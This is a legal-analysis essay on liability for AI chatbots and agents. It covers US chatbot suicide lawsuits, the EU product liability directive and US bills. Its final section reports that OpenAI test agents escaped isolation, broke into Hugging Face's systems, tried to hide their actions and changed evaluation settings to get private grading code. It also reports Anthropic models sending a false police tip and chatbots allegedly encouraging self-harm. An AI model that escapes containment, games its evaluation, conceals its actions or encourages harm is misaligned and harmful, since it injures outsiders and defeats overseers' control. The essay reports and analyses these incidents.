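Strict liability is harder to justify for a fleet that is only slightly safer than human drivers. If human drivers caused 100 crashes, 80 of them negligently, and the fleet caused 90, its manufacturer would pay for all 90 while the human drivers paid for only 80. Judging the software against a competent driver would reduce this disadvantage. Holding the keepers of human-driven cars strictly liable, as Germany does, would also reduce it, because they would then pay for all 100 crashes. Some German lawyers would still treat automated cars more harshly.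 One proposal would make the automated car's keeper bear 60% of the loss in a collision where the keepers of two similar ordinary cars would split it equally, because people expect automated cars to drive more safely. Magnus objects that a keeper should bear a larger share only if their car created a greater danger in that particular accident.

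## Chatbots in American courts and European product law

A chatbot is harder to classify as a product than a car, even a self-driving one, because it usually does harm through words. American families who blame chatbots for deaths have therefore had to argue that chatbots are products. The European Union has mostly settled the question through legislation that member states must apply from 9 December 2026.

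### Product, service or speech

If a chatbot is a product, the company that sells it can be liable for a defect without proof of negligence, and so can the makers of defective components. If it is a service, like a doctor's advice, the claimant normally has to prove negligence. If its replies are speech, the company can invoke the First Amendment to the US Constitution, which may defeat the claim under either rule.

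American courts have long refused to treat ideas as products. In 1991 a federal appeals court, applying California law, rejected a suit by two people who needed liver transplants after relying on an encyclopedia of mushrooms to decide which ones were safe to eat. Courts had treated aeronautical charts as products, but the judges compared a chart to a compass and the encyclopedia to a book on how to use one. They suggested that software that fails to do its job might also be a product. A chatbot resembles both a product and a book of ideas, because it is software but can give the same bad advice about mushrooms as a book.

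Courts traditionally hesitated to apply strict products liability to software, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *Software Gains New Status as a Product Under Strict Liability Law*. More recently they have asked which part of the software caused the harm. *New Trends in Potential Liabilities of Generative AI Developers and Providers* (Rinkerman, 2026) describes two cases. A mother claimed that the video game *Mortal Kombat* had inspired a player to stab her son, and a federal court held in 2002 that the game was not a product, because the alleged harm came from its ideas. Twenty years later, a Florida court treated the Lyft app as a product in a suit by someone hit by a Lyft driver, because the alleged defect lay in the app and not in anything it expressed.

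California trial judges have reached different results in two early-stage rulings, neither of which binds other judges. In Los Angeles Superior Court's *Social Media Cases* (2023), Judge Carolyn Kuhl rejected strict products liability claims against social media companies but let negligence claims continue. A few weeks later, McLaughlin (2023) held in *Argast vs Uber Technologies Inc* that alleging the Uber app was a product was enough for the claim to go forward.

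Even if a chatbot is a product, a claim about its design will be close to a negligence claim in the many states that require the plaintiff to show a reasonable alternative design. Product status helps plaintiffs more in states that use the consumer-expectations test.

### Garcia v. Character Technologies

Sewell Setzer III, a fourteen-year-old in Florida, became attached to a chatbot on Character.AI, an app whose chatbots imitate real and fictional people. His was based on Daenerys Targaryen from *Game of Thrones*. In February 2024 he asked the chatbot what would happen if he came home to it right away. Its reply encouraged him to, and he then took his own life. That October his mother, Megan Garcia, sued Character Technologies, its founders Noam Shazeer and Daniel De Freitas, and Google.

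The company asked Judge Anne Conway to dismiss the case. It argued that the First Amendment protected the chatbot's replies, as it had protected songs, films and video games in earlier suits over suicides. It also argued that products liability does not cover a service or intangible content.

In May 2025 Conway let most of the claims proceed. She treated the app as a product for claims about defects in the app, but not for claims about ideas or expressions within it. She reasoned that the harmful exchanges "were only possible because of the alleged design defects", which included the failure to check users' ages. She also said she was not prepared to hold at that stage that the chatbot's output was speech.

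An age check is clearly design rather than expression, because a court can assess it without reading any messages. But Garcia also complained that the chatbot was designed to seem human. The legal publisher Chambers' *Product Liability and Safety 2026* (2026) interprets the ruling as being about how the system worked, not the expressiveness of individual messages. The two are difficult to separate in a language model, because the same training that gives a character an affectionate manner also produces its affectionate messages. If courts call every such choice "design", the First Amendment defence will give companies little protection, but if they call it "expression", a company could escape products liability for the features most likely to hurt a vulnerable user.

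Conway also let the claims against Google continue. Garcia alleged that Google contributed technology and computing power, helped build its models into the app, and knew from its own research that the models could endanger users. If this is true, Google differs greatly from DuPont, which only sold material to makers of jaw implants.

According to Rinkerman, Conway denied the two founders' request to leave the case but allowed them to renew it after Garcia's lawyers had gathered evidence on whether the court had jurisdiction over them. Tech Justice Law Project, an advocacy group that represented Garcia, went further, saying the founders were subject to the court's jurisdiction because of their personal involvement.

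At this stage a judge must assume that the claimant's factual allegations are true, so Conway did not decide whether the app was defective or whether a defect caused Sewell's death. In July 2025 she refused to let the defendants appeal immediately, and on 7 January 2026 the parties announced a settlement on largely undisclosed terms. No jury heard the evidence, and no appeals court reviewed her reasoning. Other judges may find it persuasive but don't have to follow it.

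### The lawsuits over ChatGPT

Matthew and Maria Raine sued OpenAI in San Francisco in August 2025 after their sixteen-year-old son, Adam, died by suicide. They allege that ChatGPT encouraged him and helped him plan his death. Their claims include strict products liability, negligence and wrongful death, according to Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide* (2025).

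The Raines allege that OpenAI already had technology that blocked requests for copyrighted material but chose not to use it for conversations about self-harm. This could be especially useful to them because, if it is true, they could point to a safer design within ChatGPT itself without paying engineers to devise one. OpenAI could reply that recognising a person in danger is much harder than recognising a request for song lyrics, and that cutting off a distressed user might also do harm.

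OpenAI denies responsibility. In its formal answer in November 2025, it argued that Adam had misused ChatGPT in breach of its terms and that the chatbot had directed him more than 100 times to seek help. On the day the Raines sued, the company published plans to improve its safeguards and acknowledged that the existing ones could become less reliable in long conversations.

*First County Bank v. OpenAI* arose after Stein-Erik Soelberg, a former technology worker in Connecticut, killed his mother, Suzanne Adams, and then himself in August 2025. The bank, as executor of her estate, alleges that ChatGPT persuaded him that people were conspiring against him. The bank wrote in its complaint, as quoted by Courthouse News, that the chatbot "eagerly accepted every seed of Stein-Erik's delusional thinking".

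Products liability protects bystanders, so the bank does not need to show that Adams used ChatGPT herself. OpenAI also can't argue that she agreed to its terms. But the bank must connect the chatbot to a deliberate killing, and courts often release a defendant from liability when someone else's crime was unforeseeable.

Soelberg's own estate has sued OpenAI in federal court, in a case focused on his suicide. OpenAI asked the court to dismiss or pause it because of the bank's case in state court. Daily Journal's *OpenAI federal wrongful death suit over chatbot role won't be halted* (2026) reports that Judge Richard Seeborg refused in April because he doubted the state case would resolve everything in the federal one. He did not rule on whether ChatGPT was to blame.

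In San Francisco Superior Court's *Order Re* (2026), Judge Stephen Murphy grouped the Raine and First County Bank cases with ten others on 3 February, over the objections of the Raines and the bank. He paused all twelve until a judge was assigned to manage them. The order was procedural and made no findings about ChatGPT. On 1 December 2026, KQED's *Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths* described the families as still learning whether the law can hold the company responsible. The families' accounts of what ChatGPT did, and OpenAI's reply, remain allegations.

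Causation will be difficult to prove even if the courts agree that ChatGPT is a product. The petition to group the cases cites OpenAI's figure of more than 700 million weekly users in August 2025. Worldwide, about 9 people in every 100,000 die by suicide each year. At that rate, about 63,000 of ChatGPT's users would die by suicide in a year even if the chatbot had no effect. People exposed to radiation face a similar problem when they try to prove what caused their cancer. These families have much better evidence than they do, because jurors can read how a conversation developed, but the chat records cannot show what the person would have done without the chatbot.

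Three of the eight cases discussed in that petition do not involve a death, according to the list in The Volokh Conspiracy's *The 12 Cases Consolidated as ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026). Courts limit claims by people who suffered only distress or financial loss, whether the rule is strict liability or negligence.

Vandana Joshi, whose husband died in a mass shooting at Florida State University in April 2025, is suing OpenAI in Florida. She alleges that ChatGPT helped the gunman choose weapons and a busy time of day, and that OpenAI should have had a way to refer such conversations to a human. OpenAI answered in a filing, covered by Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*, that it could not have known what the gunman planned and had no duty to warn anyone. It has also invoked the First Amendment. In her complaint, Joshi tries to pre-empt another defence,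 based on a 1996 federal law that stops courts from treating websites as the publishers of other people's content. OpenAI would find that defence hard to use, because ChatGPT composes its own replies.

State governments have found a way to avoid the classification problem. Florida sued OpenAI in June 2026, and eight attorneys general did so on 14 October. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) explains that the eight mainly accuse the company of making unfounded claims that its products were safe. A company can mislead customers in this way about either a product or a service. This approach may punish false advertising, but it gives a company that makes no promises less reason to improve its chatbot.

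### California, Congress and New Jersey

Under California's AB 316, in force since January 2026, a defendant that developed, modified or used an AI system cannot defend itself by arguing that the AI caused the harm autonomously. The law preserves other defences, including arguments about causation, foreseeability and other people's fault.

Suppose a company's AI agent deletes a customer's files without instructions. Under AB 316, the company cannot escape liability by arguing that the agent acted on its own. It can still argue that careful testing would not have revealed the problem, and if that is true, a customer suing for negligence would lose. AB 316 is therefore much narrower than vicarious liability, which would make the company liable for the agent's actions as it is for an employee's. The law may not change many results, since a court would probably have been reluctant to let a company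 blame its own software.

The AI LEAD Act, a bill by the US senators Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley, would create a federal right to sue over harm from AI systems. *Aligning Incentives for Leadership, Excellence, and Advancement in Development (AI LEAD) Act*, the senators' summary of the bill, lists four kinds of claim against developers. Claims for defective design and failure to warn require proof that the developer failed to take reasonable care. The other two don't require that proof, so a claimant could win by showing that the system broke an express promise, or that it was defective and unreasonably dangerous, a test borrowed from section 402A of the Restatement.

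Courts would have to work out how a claim that a design is unreasonably dangerous differs from a negligence claim. A claimant who could not prove that a chatbot's design was careless might describe the same design as unreasonably dangerous. Judges could accept this, which would make developers strictly liable for design, or they could require proof of carelessness anyway, as many did under section 402A.

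The bill treats deployers, the businesses that use a developer's AI, more leniently than developers. A deployer would be liable like a developer if it substantially modified the system or intentionally misused it. It could also have to pay in the developer's place if the developer were insolvent or beyond the court's reach, and might then try to recover the money. This gives deployers some reason to avoid developers that could not pay. Oil companies lack that incentive when they sell old wells to poor buyers. Companies could not use contracts to waive claims or unreasonably limit liability, and stronger state laws would remain in force. The bill would also cover harm that occurred before it became law, which would compensate more victims but could not change how careful developers had been.

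Congress has not passed the AI LEAD Act, and the bill will lapse when the current Congress ends in January 2027.

New Jersey's A5607 would go further. *New Jersey bill aims to hold AI chatbots to a higher standard* (Giella, 2026) reports that providers would have a duty to ensure their chatbots do not injure users, and could be liable even if they exercised all reasonable care. The bill would cover general-purpose chatbots and the businesses that distribute them. It passed one state Assembly committee in October 2026 by five votes to one, with one abstention, and was before another in mid-November. A rival bill, A5090, would fine AI companies $20,000 for each failure to prevent certain harms but would excuse those that made reasonable efforts.

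| Measure | Status in December 2026 | Must the claimant prove a lack of reasonable care? |
|---|---|---|
| California AB 316 | In force | Yes, if suing for negligence; the law only removes a defence |
| AI LEAD Act | Not passed | Yes for design and warnings; no for broken promises and unreasonably dangerous defects |
| New Jersey A5607 | Not passed | No |

A5607 would make developers responsible for precautions that no court could check, such as how thoroughly they tested a model in long conversations. Its weakness is its heavy reliance on causation. A chatbot can accurately answer a question about medicine, and the user can then take an overdose. If the court did not require a defect in the answer, it would need another way to decide whether the chatbot or the user caused the injury. Companies might respond by refusing to discuss medicine at all, which would also hurt the many people who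 benefit from the answers. Giella describes the duty as protecting users, so it might not cover a bystander such as Suzanne Adams.

### The new European rules

European countries have applied strict liability to defective products since a 1985 directive, an EU law that each member state implements through its own laws. The European Commission's *Liability for defective products* describes the directive as a balance between consumers and producers. Directive 2024/2853 replaces it for products put on the market after 9 December 2026.

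The new directive defines software, including AI systems, as a product, whether it runs on the customer's device or on the company's servers. Free and open-source software is exempt if its makers supply it outside a commercial activity. A business that sells another company's AI agent under its own brand counts as a manufacturer, so victims can sue it. In *Neue Produkthaftung*, Januschewsky (2026), an Austrian who is about to release an app, compares the new position of software makers to that of a kettle maker. He thinks the directive matters more than the EU's AI Act to small firms that build their own software.

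The directive still does not treat information as a product, which leaves some doubt about liability for what a chatbot says. In 2021 the EU's highest court considered an Austrian newspaper column that told readers to leave grated horseradish on their skin for two to five hours, when it should have said minutes. A reader followed the advice and had a painful reaction. The court held that the mistake did not make the newspaper a defective product. If a chatbot gave the same advice, its maker could argue that only the information was wrong. The better answer is probably that the software malfunctioned, because it composed the advice itself, whereas the printed newspaper only carried someone else's. No court has yet applied the new directive to this question.

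#### What counts as a defect

A product is defective if it does not provide the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires. This standard resembles the American consumer-expectations test, and a claimant does not have to propose an alternative design. The court considers the product's cybersecurity, its ability to keep learning after release, how people can be expected to use it, how the company presented it and the needs of the group it is meant for. A companion chatbot for teenagers would therefore have to be safer for a vulnerable child than a program for accountants would.

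Under the 1985 directive, a manufacturer could escape liability by showing that the defect had probably arisen after the sale. The new directive removes this defence when the defect results from a software update, or the lack of a safety update, within the manufacturer's control. A developer could be liable if an update made its chatbot more willing to encourage delusions, or if the developer learned of such a problem and did not fix it.

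#### Evidence and presumptions

Claimants still have to prove the defect, the harm and the link between them, but the directive makes this easier. A claimant who presents enough evidence to make the claim plausible can ask the court to order the company to disclose relevant evidence. The court must keep the order proportionate and protect trade secrets. American courts already require extensive disclosure before trial, but many European courts do not.

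In some situations the court must presume part of the claim unless the company disproves it.

| What the court presumes | When |
|---|---|
| A defect | The company fails to disclose evidence as ordered |
| A defect | The product breaks a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent that kind of harm |
| A defect | An obvious malfunction caused the harm during foreseeable use |
| Causation | The product was defective, and the harm is typical of that defect |
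| A defect, causation or both | Technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult, and the claimant shows that the defect or the link is likely |

The rule on malfunctions works much like the inference in *Byrne v. Boadle*. The rule on complexity could matter most for AI, because even a developer may not be able to explain why a model produced a particular reply. This second rule would probably help someone hurt by a medical robot more than a family like the Raines. The family would mainly struggle to show why a person acted as he did, which would be hard even if the software were simple.

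#### Defects that nobody could have found

A manufacturer is not liable if scientific and technical knowledge was too limited for anyone to discover the defect while the manufacturer controlled the product. The test is objective, so a company cannot rely on its own ignorance. Member states can restrict this defence for particular kinds of product if the public interest justifies it.

The defence partly weakens strict liability for new technology, because a company that owes nothing for undiscoverable defects has less reason to look for them. Its reach depends largely on how specifically courts describe the defect. In 1995 Germany's highest civil court refused the defence to a company whose mineral water bottle had exploded, because bottles were known to explode sometimes, even if no test could have found the flaw in that one. By the same reasoning, a chatbot developer could not use the defence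 merely because nobody had predicted a particular reply encouraging self-harm, since the danger of such replies is now well known. The defence would still cover a kind of failure that no researcher had imagined.

#### Harm the directive leaves out

Under the new EU directive, only individuals can claim compensation. They can recover for death, physical injury, medically recognised psychological harm, damaged property, and lost or corrupted data. They cannot recover for damage to the defective product itself, or to property and data used only for work. The directive drops the old rule that excluded the first €500 of property damage.

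The directive does not cover purely financial loss, breaches of privacy or discrimination. ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026) gives the example of the bank JPMorgan, which leaves customers to bear the losses caused by their AI agents. The directive would not help a customer whose agent lost heavily on a trade, although national contract or negligence law might. This gap is large because many of the most likely harms from AI agents are financial.

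### Countries that miss the deadline

Austria will be late in enacting the directive. Its government consulted on a draft law until 12 November 2026 but had not sent a bill to parliament by 4 December, according to Januschewsky. A directive does not normally let one private party sue another until a national law puts it into effect, so an Austrian injured by a defective chatbot in January could have to rely on the old law. Judges must interpret that law in line with the directive as far as its wording allows. They might therefore accept software as a product, but they would struggle to add presumptions that the old law does not contain. The victim might instead seek compensation from the Austrian state for failing to enact the directive in time.

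Chatbots already on the market stay under the 1985 rules, even in countries that meet the deadline. But a substantially modified chatbot can count as a new product, and developers replace their models so often that the older rules will soon matter little for chatbots.

### The directive the EU abandoned

The European Commission proposed a second law, the AI Liability Directive, in September 2022. It would have kept fault as the basis of liability but made it easier to link the fault to the harm. A claimant would have had to prove that a company breached a duty of care, that the breach had probably affected the AI system's output, and that the output caused the harm. The court would then have presumed that the breach led to the output. Courts could also have ordered companies to disclose evidence about high-risk systems.

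Suppose an employer ignores its duty to monitor an AI system that ranks job applicants, and the system rejects a qualified woman because of her sex. She has no claim under the product directive, because it does not cover discrimination. Under the abandoned proposal, she could have sued the employer under national law without showing exactly how better monitoring would have changed the ranking. Businesses could have used the same rules to claim for their own losses.

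The Commission announced in February 2025 that it intended to withdraw the proposal, saying it saw "no foreseeable agreement" between the governments and the Parliament. Stanciuc (2026), in *Von der Leyen's centrist allies clash over AI liability rules*, describes the withdrawal as part of a drive to simplify EU law and make Europe more competitive. Opponents also thought the new product directive and the AI Act, which sets safety rules for AI, had made the proposal unnecessary.

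Members of the European Parliament reopened the argument over the withdrawn directive in October 2026, after AI agents had broken into other companies' systems during testing. Alex Agius Saliba, a Maltese Socialist, called the withdrawal "a big mistake". Kim van Sparrentak, a Dutch Green, said that when a phone charger explodes, nobody calls it innovative and people hold its manufacturer liable. Arba Kokalari, a Swedish member of the centre-right, answered that the AI Act already gave Europe a full rulebook. The dispute does not strictly follow party lines. Risto Uuk of the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit, named the centre-right member Axel Voss among those who see gaps in the law, in an interview for *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?* (Jahangir, 2026). Voss had led the Parliament's work on the directive and opposed its withdrawal.

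Kokalari's answer does not address compensation. Regulators can fine a company under the AI Act, but the money does not go to the people it harmed. Van Sparrentak's comparison is not quite right either, because the new product directive will already treat an AI system that injures someone much like a faulty charger. A further law would mainly help people the directive leaves out, such as the rejected job applicant, a business whose computers an AI agent has damaged, and anyone harmed by a model its developer was still testing and had never put on the market.

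## The July 2026 break-in by OpenAI agents and the bills that followed

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which runs a platform for sharing AI models. The incident is a simpler test of existing law than the chatbot lawsuits. OpenAI built and ran the agents itself, so nobody has to divide the blame between a developer and a deployer, and Hugging Face was an outsider that had agreed to nothing. Even so, Hugging Face might struggle to recover its losses under any of the usual rules. By December, members of Congress had made three proposals to change that.

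### What the agents did

OpenAI was running an evaluation of cybersecurity skills such as hacking. METR, an independent evaluator of AI systems, later investigated and found that about 1,200 agents that should have been isolated from one another had communicated through an unsanctioned message board (*Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration...*, August 2026). About 700 of them joined the attack. METR concluded that they mainly seemed to be trying to learn how OpenAI scored the evaluation, not to steal the answers. A Taiwanese news report, *美國參議員推AI Agent責任法案 防範惡意自動化攻擊* (葉, 2026), adds that the agents tried to take data and hide what they had done.

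According to OpenAI's account, quoted by Zvi Mowshowitz in *AI #195* (November 2026), five agents also ran commands on the company's own research computers on 19 July, building on the work of others. They changed the evaluation's settings and retrieved private grading code.

AI agents put outsiders other than Hugging Face at risk. At a Senate hearing on 30 September, Josh Hawley listed recent attacks on the US Commerce and Education Departments, the Securities and Exchange Commission, the Australian government, and several companies and universities.

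### Was OpenAI careless?

In a negligence suit, OpenAI would find it hard to argue that a break-in was unforeseeable. It was measuring how well its agents could hack, so it knew that they might succeed. The fact that nobody had predicted the message board would not help OpenAI much, because the exact sequence of events matters much less than the kind of harm. OpenAI also could not blame the agents in a Californian court, because AB 316 rules out that defence.

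Deciding how much containment was reasonable is much harder. Suppose a developer runs a hacking test that has a 2% chance of ending in a break-in costing outsiders $20 million. Close monitoring costs $50,000 and lowers the chance to 1%. Disconnecting the test from the internet lowers it further, to 0.1%, but costs another $250,000 because engineers have to build imitation websites for the agents to use.

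| Precaution | Extra cost | Harm prevented if a break-in costs $20 million | Harm prevented if it costs $40 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monitoring | $50,000 | $200,000 | $400,000 |
| Disconnection as well | $250,000 | $180,000 | $360,000 |

Under the Hand formula, a developer that skips the monitoring is negligent in either case. A developer that monitors but stays connected is negligent only if a break-in would cost $40 million. Real courts have no accident record for estimating the chance or cost of a break-in, so an honest jury could decide either way about the same test.

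OpenAI might reply that other developers tested their models in much the same way. Hand rejected that kind of defence in the tugboat radio case, and it would be weaker here because so few companies run these tests that they could all be too slow to adopt precautions.

Hugging Face could also use the argument that succeeded in *Byrne v. Boadle*. It could say that OpenAI meant to isolate the agents, and that isolated agents do not break into another company unless someone has been careless. But Pollock could rely on common experience of barrels. Nobody has comparable experience of how often 1,200 capable agents escape from a carefully built test, and it may be fairly often. The lawyer Donald Hawthorne raises this possibility in *Tort Liability When AI Goes Rogue*. He argues that if reasonable care cannot eliminate the danger that agents pose to outsiders, companies must consider whether negligence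 is an adequate framework at all.

Evidence would be less of a problem than usual. The Future of Life Institute (2026), which has drafted its own strict liability bill, argues that victims cannot prove negligence when the safety choices are "locked inside" a few laboratories. In this case, an independent evaluator examined the agents' behaviour and published its findings within weeks. Future victims may have less evidence, since a developer that expects a lawsuit has a reason to keep investigators out. Agents' records may also become harder to interpret. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, warned senators at the September hearing that within twelve months models might develop a language humans cannot understand.

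### What could Hugging Face recover?

Even if Hugging Face proved carelessness, it might not be able to recover damages. A company recovering from a break-in typically pays people to find out what the intruder did, rebuild affected machines and reassure customers. It may also lose business while its service is down. These losses are financial, and the businesses near the Los Angeles gas leak could not recover their financial losses.

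The California Supreme Court's worry about where to draw the line is weaker here because Hugging Face was the direct target of the attack, whereas the martial arts school was only near a leak. But the usual exception would not apply, because OpenAI was not carrying out a transaction for Hugging Face's benefit.

Hugging Face might argue instead that the agents damaged its property, but courts disagree about whether lost or altered data counts as property damage. California also limits a related tort, trespass to chattels, which covers deliberate interference with someone's belongings, including computers. In *Intel v. Hamidi* (2003), the California Supreme Court rejected Intel's claim against a former employee who had sent critical emails to thousands of its staff, because the emails had neither damaged its computers nor impaired how they worked. A claim against an intruder that only reads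 files might fail for the same reason. Hugging Face would also have to show intent, which is the main difficulty with the hacking statute as well.

Ramakrishnan's proposal to widen the duty of care would fill this gap, since breaking into a company's computers closely resembles serious human wrongdoing.

### The rules that do not need carelessness

Products liability does not apply to an internal test, because OpenAI was using the agents itself and had not sold or supplied them to anyone. Similarly, if a carmaker's prototype left the company's test track and hit a neighbour's wall, the neighbour could sue for negligence but not for the sale of a defective car. Products liability would probably still not apply if OpenAI had already been selling the same model, because none of those sales would have caused the break-in.

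This matters because developers are likely to run their most capable and least understood models internally first. A developer that delays a release to make a model safer also delays its exposure to products liability, even though the model could harm outsiders in the meantime. The new European directive has the same gap.

Vicarious liability seems closer to the facts. If 700 OpenAI employees had left an exercise and broken into Hugging Face, Hugging Face would have sued OpenAI. But software cannot commit a tort, because it owes nobody a legal duty. The American Law Institute's Restatement (Third) of Agency, published in 2006, treats a computer program as an instrument of the person who uses it, not as an agent in the legal sense.

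A court could avoid this problem by asking whether a human employee who did the same thing would have committed a tort. It would then have to decide which of the agents' actions were part of their job. Employers are generally not liable for what employees do for purely personal ends. METR found that the agents were mainly trying to discover how OpenAI scored them, which resembles an employee breaking into an office to see his own appraisal. A court might say that such an employee was acting for himself rather than his employer. That would be a poor reason to excuse an AI developer, because agents have no private lives and they pursue high scores because of how the developer trained them.

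Under the Restatement (Third), an activity is abnormally dangerous only if it creates a highly significant risk of physical harm. Testing agents that can hack might qualify if the agents could reach a hospital or a power station, but the break-in at Hugging Face did not cause physical harm.

### Who intended to hack?

The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main federal hacking statute, would solve the damages problem. It allows civil suits by victims as well as criminal prosecution, and its definition of loss includes the cost of responding to an attack, assessing the damage and restoring data. A victim usually needs to show losses of at least $5,000 within a year, which a company the size of Hugging Face could easily do.

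The obstacle is intent, because the Act's main offences require someone to intentionally access a computer without authorisation or intentionally damage one. One offence covers damage caused recklessly, but the access must still be intentional.

OpenAI's staff intended the agents to hack inside the test, but METR found nothing to suggest that they wanted the agents to attack Hugging Face. A company's intent normally comes from the people who work for it, so if no employee intended the access, the company did not either. The agents' planning looks like intent, but the Act applies to people and organisations. Paul Ohm, a law professor at Georgetown University, told the September hearing that it is hard under existing law to hold anyone responsible for what AI agents do, particularly for computer crimes that no human intended.

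The outcome could change if employees learned of an attack and let it continue. Suppose an engineer sees at noon that agents are inside another company's network and leaves them running until midnight to finish the test. A prosecutor could argue that the engineer intended the access from noon on. The statute therefore gives a developer a reason to stop an attack it knows about, but almost no reason to prevent or look for attacks.

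A victim could not avoid this problem by arguing that the agents were badly designed, because the Act does not allow suits under it for the negligent design or manufacture of software. Congress included that rule to protect companies whose programs have security flaws that hackers exploit, but it would also protect a developer whose program does the hacking.

| Rule | Main obstacle for Hugging Face |
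|---|---|
| Negligence | Most of its losses were probably financial |
| Products liability | OpenAI had not sold or supplied the agents |
| Vicarious liability | Software cannot commit a tort |
| Abnormally dangerous activity | The risk must be one of physical harm |
| Computer Fraud and Abuse Act | Nobody at OpenAI seems to have intended the break-in |

### The administration's preference for lawsuits

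The Trump administration has mostly argued that existing law is enough. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and David Sacks, formerly the White House's AI adviser, prefer liability to new safety rules. Bessent told Congress in September that safety is best guaranteed if "the creators are liable for what they build and generate" (Stanciuc, 2026, *Trump's AI liability push leaves rogue-agent blame unclear*). Taken literally, his statement describes strict liability, whereas existing law mostly holds creators liable only when they are careless.

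Donald Trump has also said that the Justice Department should intervene if models get out of hand. *Trump's AI Liability Push Opens Blame Game for Models Gone Rogue* (Eastland, 2026) reports that a new White House task force, the Super Intelligence Force, warned developers on 9 October that they must disclose incidents immediately and remedy any harm. Anthropic had just disclosed that its models sent a false tip to the police during testing. The task force did not say what would happen to a company that ignored the warning.

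Gabriel Weil, who now works at the University of Houston, disagrees that existing law is enough. He warned that an agent might behave in a way that would make a person a criminal, "and yet no one could be liable under current law". Ben Hayum, a researcher at the Center for a New American Security, a think tank, told Eastland that it is unsettled whether AI companies are legally responsible for securing their models against contributing to harm, and whether users share responsibility for the instructions they give.

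The best argument for the administration's position is that judges have often extended old rules to new technologies without waiting for a legislature. Cardozo held Buick responsible to MacPherson without a statute, and a court today could hold that a developer owes a duty of care to the companies its agents might attack. Judges could also develop the law in response to real incidents, whereas Congress has to guess what the next one will be.

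Weil's warning is too broad if it covers every civil claim. If an escaped agent shut down a hospital's equipment and a patient died, the family could sue for negligence, and a developer that had barely tried to contain the agent would probably lose. His warning is much more convincing for claims over financial losses, claims against careful developers, and claims under the hacking statute. These cases cover a large share of what agents are likely to do. Judges also change the law slowly. Traynor waited nineteen years for his colleagues to accept strict products liability, and AI developers would release many models in that time.

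Relying on existing law also means that victims must pay to find out what that law is. Hugging Face might spend years in court to establish whether the rule on financial loss applies to its case, and the companies could still settle privately, as happened in *Garcia v. Character Technologies*. A settlement would leave the next victim almost as unsure of the law as Hugging Face is now.

The administration no longer seems to rely on lawsuits alone. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that in December the Super Intelligence Force gave frontier developers until the end of the month to hire external safety auditors. It also describes the administration's current approach as, in effect, requiring approval before a company releases an advanced model.

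### California's suit

California sued OpenAI on 16 November, calling the attack on Hugging Face a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards (*California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public by building AI without safeguards*, Los Angeles Times, November 2026). The suit goes further than those that eight attorneys general brought in October, which mainly concerned what OpenAI had told the public about safety.

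OpenAI has called the break-in a "warning shot". In court, that description could support a defence that the attack was unforeseeable, because it implies that the company had not expected anything like it. It also makes the same defence nearly useless for any later incident, because a developer that has been warned can foresee another escape.

A state can be a more effective claimant than a victim. The limits on recovering financial losses matter much less when a state seeks penalties or a court order. A state also has no commercial relationship with OpenAI to protect, while a company in the AI business may prefer not to sue one of the largest developers. But penalties normally go to the government, so Hugging Face would not necessarily receive money for repairs if California won.

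The court hearing the suit has not yet ruled on whether OpenAI's safeguards were inadequate. A ruling would be valuable even if OpenAI won, because it would be among the first on what reasonable containment of AI agents requires.

### Three proposals in Congress

The three federal proposals differ mainly in whether a careful developer would have to pay.

| | AI Agent Accountability Act | CLAIM Act draft | SAFE AI Act draft |
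|---|---|---|---|
| Main sponsors | Senators Josh Hawley and Chris Murphy | Representative Lori Trahan | Representatives Don Beyer, Sara Jacobs and Celeste Maloy |
| Who pays | Developers and operators of AI agents | Developers | Developers |
| For what | Damage or loss from hacking | Harm to third parties | Unintended actions that models take against third parties |
| Standard for developers | Failure to take reasonable precautions against hacking | Liability despite reasonable care | Liability for the model's action |
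| Likely defences | The safeguards were reasonable, or the developer could not have known the agent could hack | The agent did not cause the harm | Someone intended the action, or the model did not take it |
| Status in December 2026 | Introduced around 1 October | Draft released on 7 October | Outline released on 19 November, followed by a discussion draft |

#### Hawley and Murphy

A bill from Hawley, a Republican, and Murphy, a Democrat, would amend the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act. It would impose both criminal and civil liability for hacking (Graham, 2026, *AI firms should be held liable for their models' actions, lawmakers say*). An operator, the person or business running an agent, would be liable if it knew that the agent would recklessly cause damage or loss (葉). A developer would be liable if it knew or should have known that its agent could hack and failed to put reasonable safeguards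 in place (葉). Federal and state attorneys general could bring cases against both.

Under this bill, nobody would have to show that a human intended the break-in. OpenAI knew that its agents could hack, so a case like Hugging Face's would depend on whether the safeguards were reasonable. A negligence suit raises the same difficult question, but a victim could recover more under the hacking statute because it defines loss broadly. Developers would use the statute's sentence about negligently designed software as a defence unless the bill overrode it.

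Hawley's public position is broader than his bill. At the hearing, he called for AI developers to face product-liability standards (Krishnan, 2026, *Senators Press for Liability and Transparency After 'Rogue AI' Incident*). The bill goes further on one point, because ordinary products liability would not cover an internal test. Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for 'rogue' AI agents* (2026) notes that his call for new rules puts him at odds with the White House and much of his party.

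Murphy wants executives to face punishment too, possibly including prison. This could influence managers who expect to leave before their company pays any damages, and insurance can't protect them from prison. But the developer standard, as 葉 describes it, would allow criminal punishment based on what a person should have known, while serious crimes usually require a guilty state of mind. Because there is so little agreement on what reasonable containment involves, executives could not easily tell in advance which decisions were criminal.

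The words "should have known" do have one advantage over requiring actual knowledge, which would let a developer protect itself by never testing whether its agents could hack.

#### Trahan

Trahan, a Democrat from Massachusetts, chose strict liability. Wu (2026) reports in *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal* that her draft would make it easier for third parties to sue AI developers. Developers would be responsible for harm even if they took reasonable care. Hugging Face would have to prove only that OpenAI's agents caused its losses and that the law covered losses of that kind, not what containment OpenAI should have used.

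In the earlier example of a hacking test, if a break-in would cost $20 million, a developer will pay $50,000 for monitoring under either bill, provided a court can check the monitoring. Even with monitoring, there is a 1% chance of a break-in, so the expected harm is $200,000 per test. Outsiders bear this harm under Hawley and Murphy's bill, while the developer bears it under Trahan's draft.

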